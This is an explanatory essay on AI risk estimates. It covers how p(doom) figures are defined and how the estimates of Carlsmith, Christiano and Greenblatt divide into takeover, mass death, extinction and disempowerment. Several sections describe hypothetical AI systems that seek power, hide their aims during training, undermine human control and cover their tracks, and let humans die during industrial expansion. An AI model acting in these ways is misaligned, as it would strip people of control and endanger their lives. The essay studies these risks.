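# How individual researchers break down their AI risk estimates by outcome

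## What a probability of AI catastrophe can refer to

Many people who build, study or worry about artificial intelligence have estimated the probability that it ends in catastrophe. This estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Journalists usually quote a single headline number per person, and published lists of p(doom) values collect dozens of them. A few researchers have published a breakdown, which gives separate probabilities for separate outcomes, such as AI systems governing the world, most people dying, or nobody surviving. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, published one in April 2023. Readers can compare two breakdowns only if they know what kind of probability each contains and which futures each outcome covers.

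### Degrees of belief

Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* opens by contrasting p(doom) with John Graunt's 1662 estimate, from London parish death records, that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. No such records exist for p(doom), because humanity has never gone extinct. One could get a base rate from a wider class, such as all species or all past causes of mass death, but it is far from obvious how much that rate would bear on AI.

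A probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, compares it in *What is "p(doom)"?* to a hunch about a sports match. Someone who gives a team a 20% chance of winning should regard a four-to-one bet as fair, staking $1 to win $4, even if the two teams have never played each other. Such hunches change from day to day with whatever the person is thinking about. A bet on extinction also couldn't be settled if extinction happened, because nobody would be left.

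The argument for giving a number anyway is that words are even vaguer. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about her p(doom), she called herself an optimist. Asked whether that meant 0%, she said it was more like 15%.

The expression "p(doom)" began in the late 2000s as an in-joke among rationalists, an online community whose members often attach probabilities to their claims. It probably first appeared in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on the forum LessWrong in 2009. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn about AI in public, but it still had no agreed definition. Some people count only human extinction, while others include dystopias. Some mean a disaster before a particular date, such as 2040, while the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means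 the chance that AI ever kills us, according to Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024). King advises people to say exactly which class of events they have in mind, and a breakdown by outcome is one way to do that.

### Five outcomes

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values or care much about helping people end up governing the world. The definition does not require any deaths. Suppose AI systems come to run the large companies, the power grids, the armies and most government offices, then stop obeying any instruction that conflicts with their own aims. If they keep delivering food and electricity because it takes them little effort, and nobody dies, this is still a takeover.

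Mass death means that more than half of all humans die, which is over four billion people today. For example, two states could use AI to design weapons, and a virus that one of them engineered could escape and kill five billion people. The survivors would still have their own governments.

Extinction means that no humans remain alive. For instance, AI systems might cover the land with factories and power stations until the planet is too hot to live on and everyone in the last shelter dies. If ten thousand people survived in that shelter, the event would be a mass death rather than an extinction, even if their prospects were poor.

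Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control over their future for good. For example, people might live comfortably under AI administrators for thousands of years and elect local councils, but have no vote, strike or revolt that could ever change an important decision. An AI takeover that leaves people alive will usually lead to this outcome. It might also happen without a takeover, if humans lose control to a mix of automated markets and agencies that no particular AI system governs.

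The broadest of the five is existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It would include a worldwide dictatorship whose human rulers used AI surveillance to make themselves impossible to remove, even if nobody died.

"What the future could have been" is hard to define. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition many people in the field borrow, refers to the destruction of "humanity's longterm potential" and deliberately leaves open how to measure potential. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes problems with two possible measures. If potential is the best future still open, even the unshakeable dictatorship might not count as a catastrophe, since its rulers could in principle give up power. If potential is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability, then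 learning that the universe is much smaller than astronomers thought would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith does not resolve the problem and loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilization could realistically take.

### How the outcomes overlap

Existential catastrophe includes extinction. Mass death is also an existential catastrophe if the survivors never recover, but not if they rebuild within a few centuries. Extinction involves mass death unless the species dwindles away through falling births. Most cases of permanent disempowerment are existential catastrophes, though people disagree about the rest. Permanent disempowerment excludes extinction, since people must survive to be disempowered.

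AI takeover cuts across mass death, so that each can occur with or without the other:

| | Most people survive | Most people die |
|---|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | AI systems govern and keep supplying people with food and power | AI systems govern after a war against humans, or ruin the conditions people need to live |
| **No AI takeover** | Things go well, or go wrong in some other way, such as a permanent human dictatorship | States fight a war with AI-designed weapons, and humans still govern what is left |

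A hypothetical forecaster, Ana, gives a 10% probability to an AI takeover, 6% to mass death and 3% to extinction. The sum of these, 19%, would be meaningless, because her 6% for mass death already includes the 3% for extinction. Her probability of extinction also can't be higher than her probability of mass death, so she would contradict herself if she gave extinction 8%.

Takeover and mass death overlap, but neither contains the other, so Ana also has to estimate the probability that both happen. If she puts it at 4%, then takeover with mass death gets 4%, takeover that most people survive gets 6%, mass death without a takeover gets 2%, and neither gets 88%, which fills all four cells of the table. These probabilities can simply be added because the categories are mutually exclusive, meaning that no future belongs to two of them. The chance of a takeover, a mass death or both is therefore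 4 + 6 + 2 = 12%. She gets the same answer by adding her total figures for takeover and mass death and subtracting the overlap, 10 + 6 − 4.

The other thing to watch is whether a probability is conditional. Ana's 6% for mass death is unconditional: it takes into account that there may be no takeover and no war. The conditional probability of mass death given a takeover is the share of her takeover futures in which most people die:

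P(mass death | takeover) = P(both) / P(takeover) = 4% / 10% = 40%

The vertical bar means "given". The reverse probability, of takeover given mass death, is 67%, because a takeover has happened in 4 of every 6 of her mass-death futures. All of these figures are Ana's opinions, and quoting her 40% without its condition makes her sound almost seven times as worried about mass death as she is.

Conditional figures also help show where forecasters disagree. Suppose a second invented forecaster, Ben, puts takeover at 4% and is certain that it would kill most people. He and Ana then both give 4% to mass death through takeover, although he thinks a takeover is much less likely and much deadlier than she does. A third forecaster who puts takeover at 50% and shares Ana's 40% would arrive at 20%, despite agreeing with her about how deadly a takeover would be.

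### Counting steps instead of end states

A breakdown by outcome sorts futures by where they end up, as Ana's table does. A breakdown by steps lists things that must all happen on the way to one particular outcome, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. The report in which Carlsmith discusses Ord's definition is a detailed example. He wrote the report at the foundation Open Philanthropy and made it public in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would help those plans. The deadline for every step is 2070. The figures in the right-hand column below come from multiplying the step probabilities.

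| Carlsmith's step | Probability, given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become technically and economically practicable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in ways nobody intended are much harder to make than ones that would, yet look good enough to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power this way, with damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
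| 5. The problem grows until practically all humans have lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounds the total to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the report's six values from 2021 unchanged.

Steps 3 and 5 lower the total most. On step 3, Carlsmith is unsure how often AI systems will manage to seem safer than they are, since developers will be watching for this. On step 5, he points to the gap between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human control, and governments and companies might well respond effectively somewhere in between. Step 1 matters when comparing his estimate with other people's. An estimate that assumes such systems become feasible by 2070 leaves out the 65% for step 1, and the remaining five steps multiply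 to about 8%.

Carlsmith heavily qualifies his estimate. His low-end and high-end values for the steps gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Multiplying many steps also has known problems. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and they hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the total. As a check, he recast the argument in three steps and again got about 5%, but this is only mildly reassuring because he had grown used to thinking in six. The total is also a lower bound on the risk he describes, because AI systems could seize power by a route that skips a step, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. He leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using obedient AI to do terrible things.

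Steps 1 to 5 describe events, and in step 6 Carlsmith judges how bad the result would be. He rejects one reason to hope that AI systems which seize power would still make a good future, namely that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want the right things. A chess program whose goal is to lose gets better at losing as it gets smarter, without its goal changing to winning. He finds other grounds for optimism harder to judge: the systems might cooperate for strategic reasons, be conscious and enjoy their existence, or share some human values. The step covers only a loss of power that people did not choose, so it excludes a decision by humanity, made with full understanding, to share power with AI. Carlsmith admits he has thought little about his 95% estimate for this step, and a more optimistic reader can accept steps 1 to 5 and still reach a much lower total. *A Review of the Evidence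 for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates the two questions, with one claim that power-seeking AI will permanently disempower humanity and another that this would be an existential catastrophe.

None of Carlsmith's six numbers is about deaths. He mentions extinction as one way AI systems might disempower people, but notes that they could also gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. "Disempowerment" in his report is therefore broader than permanent disempowerment as defined above, which requires survivors. His 5% includes both extinction and a world where eight billion people live under AI rule, and his figures don't show how he would divide it between them.

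## Paul Christiano's breakdown of 2023 and his figures of 2026

In late April 2023, Paul Christiano published a short post on his views about "doom" that gives most of the split missing from Carlsmith's 5%. He was then running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded to study how to make AI do what its makers want, and had previously led OpenAI's work on aligning language models.

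That month he had also discussed the risk on the podcast Bankless. Fortune (2023) reported that he put the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at maybe 10 to 20%, and the overall chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at closer to 50-50. A journalist could have quoted him to support a p(doom) of either 15% or 50%. Christiano later explained that he wrote the post largely because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he gave on a podcast, probably these.

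### Dying and other bad futures

Christiano starts with two distinctions, one of which is between dying and having a bad future. He thinks there is a good chance of a bad future without extinction, for example because AI systems take over but leave people alive. He says a takeover might not turn out to be objectively terrible, but humanity would have given up control over its destiny, and he expects that to be pretty bad on average.

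The other distinction is between dying now and dying later. Without killing anybody directly, AI might speed up other technology so much that something else kills people soon afterwards, such as a war fought with weapons that didn't exist a few years before. Christiano would not say that those people died "from AI". He still estimates the probability of such deaths, because they would come soon in calendar time and he doubts that most people would find the distinction comforting.

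### The published figures

Christiano gives three main probabilities and breaks them into parts. Two cover the ten years after the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI able to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
| by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| by smarter AI that those systems go on to build | 7% |
| **Mass death within ten years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
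| because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| for other reasons | 9% |
| **An irreversibly damaged future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |
| AI takeover, as above | 22% |
| extinction without a takeover, as above | 9% |
| damage of some other kind | 15% |

The 15% for AI that humans build includes any takeover before human mental work is basically obsolete. The 7% covers futures in which human developers build AI safely but a failure comes later, when AI systems are doing the building.

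The 9% covers causes such as more destructive wars or terrorism, whether they follow directly from building AI or happen during the rapid change shortly afterwards. The 15% for other damage is the vaguest entry. Christiano's examples are people driving themselves crazy, a permanent dystopia and unwise commitments. An unwise commitment might be a treaty that divides up the solar system and can't be renegotiated because its enforcement is automated.

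### Sorting the figures into separate futures

The 46% already contains the takeovers and the deaths. Subtracting the overlaps gives five futures that exclude one another:

| Future | Working | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, with mass death within ten years | Christiano's figure | 11% |
| AI takeover, without mass death within ten years | 22 − 11 | 11% |
| Mass death without an AI takeover | Christiano's figure | 9% |
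| Other irreversible damage | Christiano's figure | 15% |
| None of these | 100 − 46 | 54% |

Of the 46 percentage points for an irreversibly damaged future, 26 (11 + 15), or 57%, involve no mass death within ten years, and 24 (9 + 15), or 52%, involve no AI takeover. At most 11 of these points are for AI taking over and killing nearly everybody.

The remaining 54% includes bad outcomes too, such as disasters that kill fewer than half of all people, damage that later generations repair, and anything that goes wrong more than ten years after powerful AI arrives, apart from a late takeover.

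Christiano's addition also relies on approximations. He adds 22% and 9% as if the two outcomes could not both happen, although a war could kill most people and AI systems could then take over from the survivors. He applies the ten-year limit to the 46% but not to the 22% included in it. When a reader asked about this, he answered that almost all of his takeover probability falls within the ten years, and that his views were not precise enough to distinguish the figure with the limit from the figure without it.

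A larger approximation concerns the 9%. Christiano first gives it as the probability that most people die for reasons other than a takeover, then includes it in the 46% as "additional extinction probability". But some of those mass deaths might leave survivors who recover. Christiano admitted in the comments that he had been imprecise. He had assumed that the two probabilities were very similar, which he thought was close to true, though he wasn't sure what his view was. If people eventually recovered in scenarios making up, say, 3 of the 9 points, those 3 would no longer count as irreversible damage and the total would fall to 43%.

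For the same reason, the breakdown includes no separate figure for extinction in the strict sense. The probability of extinction can't exceed the 20% for mass death within the ten years. If nearly all of the 9% is extinction, the probability lies between about 9% and 20%, depending on how much of the 11% for deadly takeovers comes from cases with no survivors.

One page of AISafety.info gives 55% where Christiano's post gives 46%. He does not seem to have revised the figure. Its three parts add up to 46%, and a reader who quoted it in the comments in a later year also wrote 46%. The page may have counted the 9% twice, which would produce 55%, but this is a guess.

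### Deaths that come after ten years

The breakdown seems to imply that a takeover has an even chance of killing most people, because 11 is half of 22. One reader pointed out that this is only a minimum. The 11% is part of the 20% for deaths within ten years of powerful AI, so it leaves out any takeover that kills most people later. If such slow deaths had a probability of 3%, for instance, the conditional probability would be

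P(mass death | takeover) = (11 + 3) / 22 = 64%

and in principle it could go as high as 100%, if every takeover that people survive at first kills most of them in the end. So 50% is the lowest value that fits Christiano's figures, and he has not said how much higher he would go. It would depend on things like whether AI systems that keep people alive in the first decade still bother in the fifth, or whether their industry slowly ruins the climate and farmland that people need. In the same comments he attributes survival mainly to AI systems caring a small amount about humans.

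Another reader wanted to know whether "dying" meant literally everyone. Christiano replied that by "most humans" he meant more than 50%, and that his probability for this was fairly close to the fraction of humanity he expected to be killed on average. The two don't have to agree. Suppose that 85% of people die, on average, in the 20% of futures with mass death, and that 4% die in the other 80% of futures. The expected fraction is then

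0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 4% = 17% + 3.2% ≈ 20%

If the expected fraction of people who die is 20%, someone chosen at random has about a one-in-five chance of being among them. This makes the 20% easier to compare with ordinary personal risks than the other numbers in the breakdown.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Christiano describes his figures as best guesses and asks readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures", a humorous way of warning that even the first digit is uncertain. His numbers vary from day to day. Asked the same question on three consecutive days, he might say 50%, then 66%, then 33%, usually without having come across new evidence in between. One reader suggested that he publish his average or usual range instead of a single day's answer.

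Swings of this size make many of the comparisons in the table unreliable. Christiano gives 26 points to bad futures without mass death and 20 to those with it, but on another day he could easily have reversed the order, so it would be a mistake to quote him as believing that most of the risk leaves most people alive. The 46% total could have been 35% or 60%. He would probably still have given each of the four bad futures a substantial probability, with none far ahead of the rest.

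He also trusts some of the figures more than others. Only the 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build has much to do with his job, and he doesn't recommend deferring even to that. He says he has only thought about the rest a bit in passing, and he definitely doesn't recommend deferring to those figures. These less-considered estimates cover 31 of the 46 points (7 + 9 + 15) and the whole question of how many people a takeover would kill.

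In a reply under the post, Christiano summarized the views behind the numbers. He considers a takeover a real possibility rather than an exotic one. He expects the world to be changing so quickly by the time powerful AI arrives that a great deal will happen in the following ten years. He thinks the world is fairly robust against extinction but much less so against a takeover or other lasting failures, because nothing outside the system would push things back on course. Survivors of a terrible war, for example, would still want to rebuild and be able to, whereas people who wanted to put things right after a takeover would have no power to do so. He added that the credences had little use except to quantify this basic stance.

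### What the figures assume about prevention

The 2023 figures already account for the efforts Christiano expected people to make against the risk. In the comments, he put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% in the post. Taken at face value, these numbers mean he expected prevention to remove about 70% of this part of the risk. If that lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover quite likely, maybe 80 to 90%, provided nothing else went wrong first.

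He was uneasy about the question because it is hard to say what "no effort" means. Companies have commercial reasons to fix an AI system that ignores its instructions, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as an effort to prevent a takeover. When pressed, he described a world in which developers sell AI to police forces and armies for enforcing the law and winning wars, and governments pass no new laws against AI. Even there he was somewhat optimistic that firms would deal with the problem, either because they wanted a good product or because their staff and managers were modestly worried.

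The exchange began when a reader put the probability of a very bad outcome above 95% if society did not respond adequately. Christiano took this as a real disagreement about how hard the problem is. No argument he had seen persuaded him that takeover was a very strong default, and he had just as little sympathy for people who were confident that the problem was unreal or easy. He said nobody knew whether AI systems would learn to behave well in training while hiding other aims, whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones that people can't check, or how much research AI systems would do before any of them could take over.

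For readers who are confident that the problem is real and hard to fix, Christiano suggested doubling his takeover probabilities, which would give 44%. If the other two entries stayed the same, the total probability of an irreversibly damaged future would rise from 46% to 68%, although those entries should be slightly lower if takeover is more likely.

### The statement of September 2026

Christiano published few numbers of this kind over the next three years. From 2024 to 2026 he headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and on 9 September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk that rapidly accelerating AI capabilities would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near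 term". In a footnote he estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

Christiano had two reasons for the change. One was that AI might soon do AI research without human help. OpenAI had predicted that systems capable of this could exist within 18 months, while Christiano guessed several months to several years. Each improvement in these systems would then help to produce further improvements. He considered the evidence very uncertain, but thought this feedback loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years or so, and the result would be superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

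The other reason was how companies train AI agents. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for getting high scores, and researchers had long worried that this could teach it to seek power, undermine human control and cover its tracks. Christiano thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than a theoretical possibility.

The two footnote figures also say something about timing. A steady risk of 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years:

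1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%

The risk has to rise to roughly 6% a year in the second and third years for the total to reach 15%. So Christiano expected the risk to grow after the first year, though he warned that his figures do not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

The statement has no figure for deaths. Christiano expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and says most people could die if that happened.

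### The lectures and interview of November 2026

Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto hosted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Some reports, including Gibbs's *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026), date the opening lecture to Tuesday 10 November, but the organiser's page for the recording, the AI Safety Foundation's *AI alignment* (2026), gives Monday 9 November. The confusion probably arose because the second lecture was on the Tuesday. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he repeated there that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high.

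*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) includes a transcript of what Christiano said on the first night. He opened with the claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which he called the most important sentence of the lecture. He declined to put a number on "high". He said that no quantitative model or comparable past event could settle whether the risk was 10% or 50%, so any figure would be somebody's subjective opinion.

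Press coverage in the following days nevertheless included several figures. Three of them circulated widely, and they have quite different origins.

In the transcript, Christiano said that if people built AI as quickly as they could, and in the easiest way, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he did not expect developers to move as fast as possible, but he thought the risk remained exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

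In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview published on 16 November 2026, Christiano said the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that significantly slowed them down (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

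"More like 10% than 1%" is a looser claim than "about 10%". It also fits his September figure of 4%, which is two and a half times smaller than 10% but four times larger than 1%, so it isn't proof that his estimate had risen. His estimate probably had risen, given what else he said that month. In the second lecture he put the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), although he called the data low-confidence. He had been struck by a burst of mathematical results from AI systems in October, which he thought outdid the previous decade of AI progress in the subject. He had also been struck by evidence from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the pace of progress had roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months.

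Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment stops people from going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. Wilkins places the quotation in the Hinton Lectures, between the coin flip and the remark that the risk remains exceptionally high, but in the transcript Christiano goes from one to the other without mentioning 20%. He may have said it elsewhere in the series or on another occasion, and a quotation that long is unlikely to be pure invention. However, its source and context are unconfirmed, so it should not be given the same weight as the other figures in a comparison.

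If the quotation is genuine, it is consistent with a 10% chance of takeover over the same period. Collateral damage could include damage from a failed takeover attempt that wrecked the power supply, which would disrupt ordinary life without putting AI systems in charge.

Christiano also told the audience in the first lecture that for most of them, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. This sounds like a probability above 50%, but it only ranks AI above every other single cause. Suppose that the commonest ordinary cause, such as cancer, accounts for a quarter of all deaths that AI doesn't cause. If p is the probability of dying in an AI accident, AI comes out ahead when

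p > 0.25 × (1 − p), that is, when p > 20%

That is about the same as the expected fraction of people killed in his 2023 figures, so he could have made nearly the same remark then. But the 2023 figure also includes deaths from wars and terrorism, which few people would call AI accidents.

### Which of the 2026 figures can be compared with 2023

Christiano's figures from the two years differ in the outcome they describe, the period they cover and what they assume people will do.

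| 2026 figure | Outcome | Period | Assumption | Closest figure from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 15% (statement, September) | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control after rapid AI progress | One year and three years from September 2026 | Realistic efforts at prevention | 22% for AI takeover, with no calendar date |
| "High risk" (lecture, November) | AI takeover | Three years from November 2026 | Realistic efforts at prevention | 22% for AI takeover, with no calendar date |
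| Coin flip (lecture, November) | AI takeover | Not stated, though he was discussing the next three years | The fastest and easiest development | About 50% for takeover by human-built AI, with no effort to avoid it |
| More like 10% than 1% (podcast, November) | AI takeover, in Constantin's account | One year from November 2026 | Less than full speed | None for a single year |
| 20% (Wilkins, unconfirmed) | Death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | Not stated | None |

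Christiano's estimates for careless development are the easiest to compare. In 2023 he gave about 50% to a takeover by human-built AI if nobody tried to prevent one, and in 2026 he gave about 50% if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. The assumptions aren't identical, because a company in a hurry might still do some safety work, and he did not say whether the 2026 estimate has a time limit. But the most natural reading is that his view of how dangerous AI is when people are careless hardly changed in three and a half years.

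His definition of a takeover also stayed nearly the same. In the lecture he described AI systems that pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He no longer mentioned whether the systems share human values or care about helping people, which was part of the 2023 definition. A benevolent AI government could fit the new wording, but he clearly did not mean one, since he called the situation terrible.

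The September figures are harder to compare with the 22%, because of the clocks. The 2023 figure has no date attached, and the risks around it run from the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that might be. The 2026 figures run from the day he gave them. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview from later in 2023, helps to connect them. His timelines for very advanced AI were then 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If that milestone is roughly the same as powerful AI, and if an early arrival is no more dangerous than a late one, his 2023 views imply a probability of takeover by 2030 of about

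15% × 22% ≈ 3%

In September 2026 Christiano gave 15% for loss of control by September 2029, about five times the 2023 figure. Both assumptions behind this comparison are rough, and an early arrival is probably more dangerous because there would be less time to prepare. Even so, the 2023 figure could reach 15% only if practically every early arrival of such AI ended in a takeover. His estimate of the near-term risk has therefore risen a great deal, and much of the increase comes from expecting advanced AI sooner. In the November interview he said his most obvious forecasting mistake had been to expect slower progress, and he gave maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

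Christiano hasn't published an update to the 22%, but his total has probably risen. If a catastrophic loss of control amounts to a takeover, then his 15% by 2029 is a minimum for the probability of takeover at any time. A total of 22% would leave only 7 points for all later years combined, which seems low for someone who thought that full automation of AI research could easily take several years.

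He hasn't updated the rest of the breakdown either. In the lecture he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or shortly afterwards if they could no longer keep their environment habitable, but he gave no probability for mass death. Halving the new 15% to get 7.5% for a takeover that kills most people by 2029 would assume that the 2023 ratio still holds, which he has not said, and that a ratio for deaths up to ten years after powerful AI also applies over a three-year period, which is doubtful. The 9% for mass death without a takeover and the 15% for other lasting damage have no counterpart in the 2026 figures, so there is no current version of his 46%.

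## The view that an AI takeover would leave many people alive

Christiano thought that if people survived a takeover, it would mostly be because AI systems cared a small amount about them, but his breakdown doesn't show how much difference he expected that to make. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to work it out in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimated that if AI systems take over, about 50% of the people now alive will die on average, and that the probability of extinction is about 25%. The 50% is the expected share of deaths, not the probability that most people die.

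Greenblatt began the notes because he thought someone else's estimates were much too low. By the time he posted them, people were arguing about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Most of the objections he received came from readers who expected more deaths than he did.

### What Greenblatt counts as takeover, death and extinction

Greenblatt defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power when they act egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other human group controls them. He excludes cases in which the systems gain power by paying or trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals, and cases in which emulated human minds, running on computers, hold an appreciable share of power. Christiano's definition does not make these exclusions.

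Greenblatt defines death more broadly than usual. If an AI system rewired everybody's brain to make them approve of it, he would count them all as dead, because they would have become very different people without giving informed consent. He treats uploading (scanning a brain and emulating it on a computer) the same way, unless the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection.

Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if every human dies because of it within 300 years, even if AI systems later create new humans from scratch. It doesn't count as extinction if people make an informed decision to stop existing or to become something inhuman. If a takeover ruined farmland so slowly that most people died decades later, and the last of them after a century or two, it would therefore count toward Greenblatt's 25% but not Christiano's 11%, which has a ten-year limit.

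### Why a tiny motive might be enough

Greenblatt thinks that if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. The systems might boil the oceans, or take apart the biosphere and eventually the whole planet for energy and raw materials.

Keeping people alive would delay the AI systems' industrial expansion. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt described how they could limit the delay. They could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, then move everyone in, pausing the expansion if necessary so that nobody died from environmental damage in the meantime, and resume expanding afterward. He guesses that this would delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

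AI systems that want to spread through space would lose resources by delaying, mainly because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Greenblatt thinks a month's delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could otherwise reach. About four billion galaxies are reachable, according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, so a billionth is about four galaxies.

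The resources the AI systems would give up depend on how much they preserve. Leaving the Earth in good condition and doing more of the building in space would delay them by under three years and probably under one, and Greenblatt still estimates the loss at around a billionth of the available resources. In the notes he suggests that keeping people only as uploads might reduce the loss to as little as a trillionth, although he later told a reader that scanning everyone would probably cause about as much delay as sheltering people. Once the expansion is under way, giving survivors a whole star would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the available resources.

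If an AI system were willing to spend a billionth of its resources on keeping people alive, industrial growth would probably not kill them. This is a stronger condition than preferring a universe with humans to the same universe without them, because a system with that preference might still let everyone die to gain one more galaxy. Greenblatt has in mind a system that would spend the resources even after learning how much else it could do with them, and he thinks people are often like this. Even someone with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Critics reply that a superintelligence is unlikely to share this trait.

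If AI systems used a billionth of their resources to keep people alive, the survivors might live in poor conditions. The systems could still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived in shelters, and Greenblatt would count those people as alive.

### Where the motive might come from

Greenblatt is about 85% confident that AI systems would have a motive of at least this size. He attributes roughly 60% of his optimism to trade and 40% to the AI systems' own preferences, though he isn't sure of the split.

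The preferences would come from training. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward them for being useful to people, which might leave some concern for humans even in systems that turn against their developers. Greenblatt thinks a weak wish to respect what existing intelligent beings want is reasonably likely to appear by default, even if companies do only as much alignment work as is commercially useful. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares this weak concern to how humans would feel about a civilization of intelligent octopuses. They probably wouldn't want it to go extinct if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

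The simplest form of trade involves aliens. AI systems that spread through space might eventually meet other civilizations, and some of those might offer them something in return for having kept humans alive. An AI system that expected this would have a selfish reason to spare some people.

Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do in return. For example, if quantum mechanics produces many branches of history and humans keep control of AI in some of them, those humans might spend a little of their wealth on whatever the AI systems in other branches value, on condition that those systems spare the people there. An AI system able to work out that the offer exists might accept it. An AI system might also suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers will reward it for sparing people.

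Keeping people alive would take so few resources that only a tiny fraction of such parties would need to be interested. Greenblatt concedes that AI systems might not care about this kind of reasoning, and that humans in other branches might have better uses for their resources.

In the comments Greenblatt later separated the two sources. He gave about 35% to AI systems caring enough by themselves to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave about 75% to trade providing enough incentive, assuming that the systems care about acausal trade and that nobody pays more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of having at least one would be

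1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%

which is almost the same as the 85% in the notes. However, he agreed with a reader that they are correlated, because both depend on how common kindness is among intelligent minds. A world where AI systems don't care about people at all is probably also one where few aliens do. The 75% also depends on its assumptions. The combined figure should therefore be lower than 84%, and he did describe himself as a bit less optimistic than when he wrote the notes.

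### How the motive could fail

Even if the motive exists, Greenblatt sees a chance of about 20% that it wouldn't be enough.

An impatient AI system might kill people even if it cared slightly about them. If it discounts the future so steeply that a month's delay would lose it more than about a millionth of everything it wants, it won't accept that delay to spare people whose survival is worth only a billionth to it. Greenblatt thinks impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient system has more reason to accept a deal that people offer it now and less to gain from ruling the universe in the distant future, especially if much of the value is gone by the time it finishes taking over.

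Competition could also make an AI give up more resources to keep people alive. If several AI systems were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down together, any system that stopped to build shelters might lose a large part of its resources to the others, far more than a billionth.

The third reason is that AI systems might never get round to keeping people alive. People and organizations almost never handle tiny priorities well when these take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. An AI system running a huge industrial expansion might be better able to do so, and Greenblatt considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

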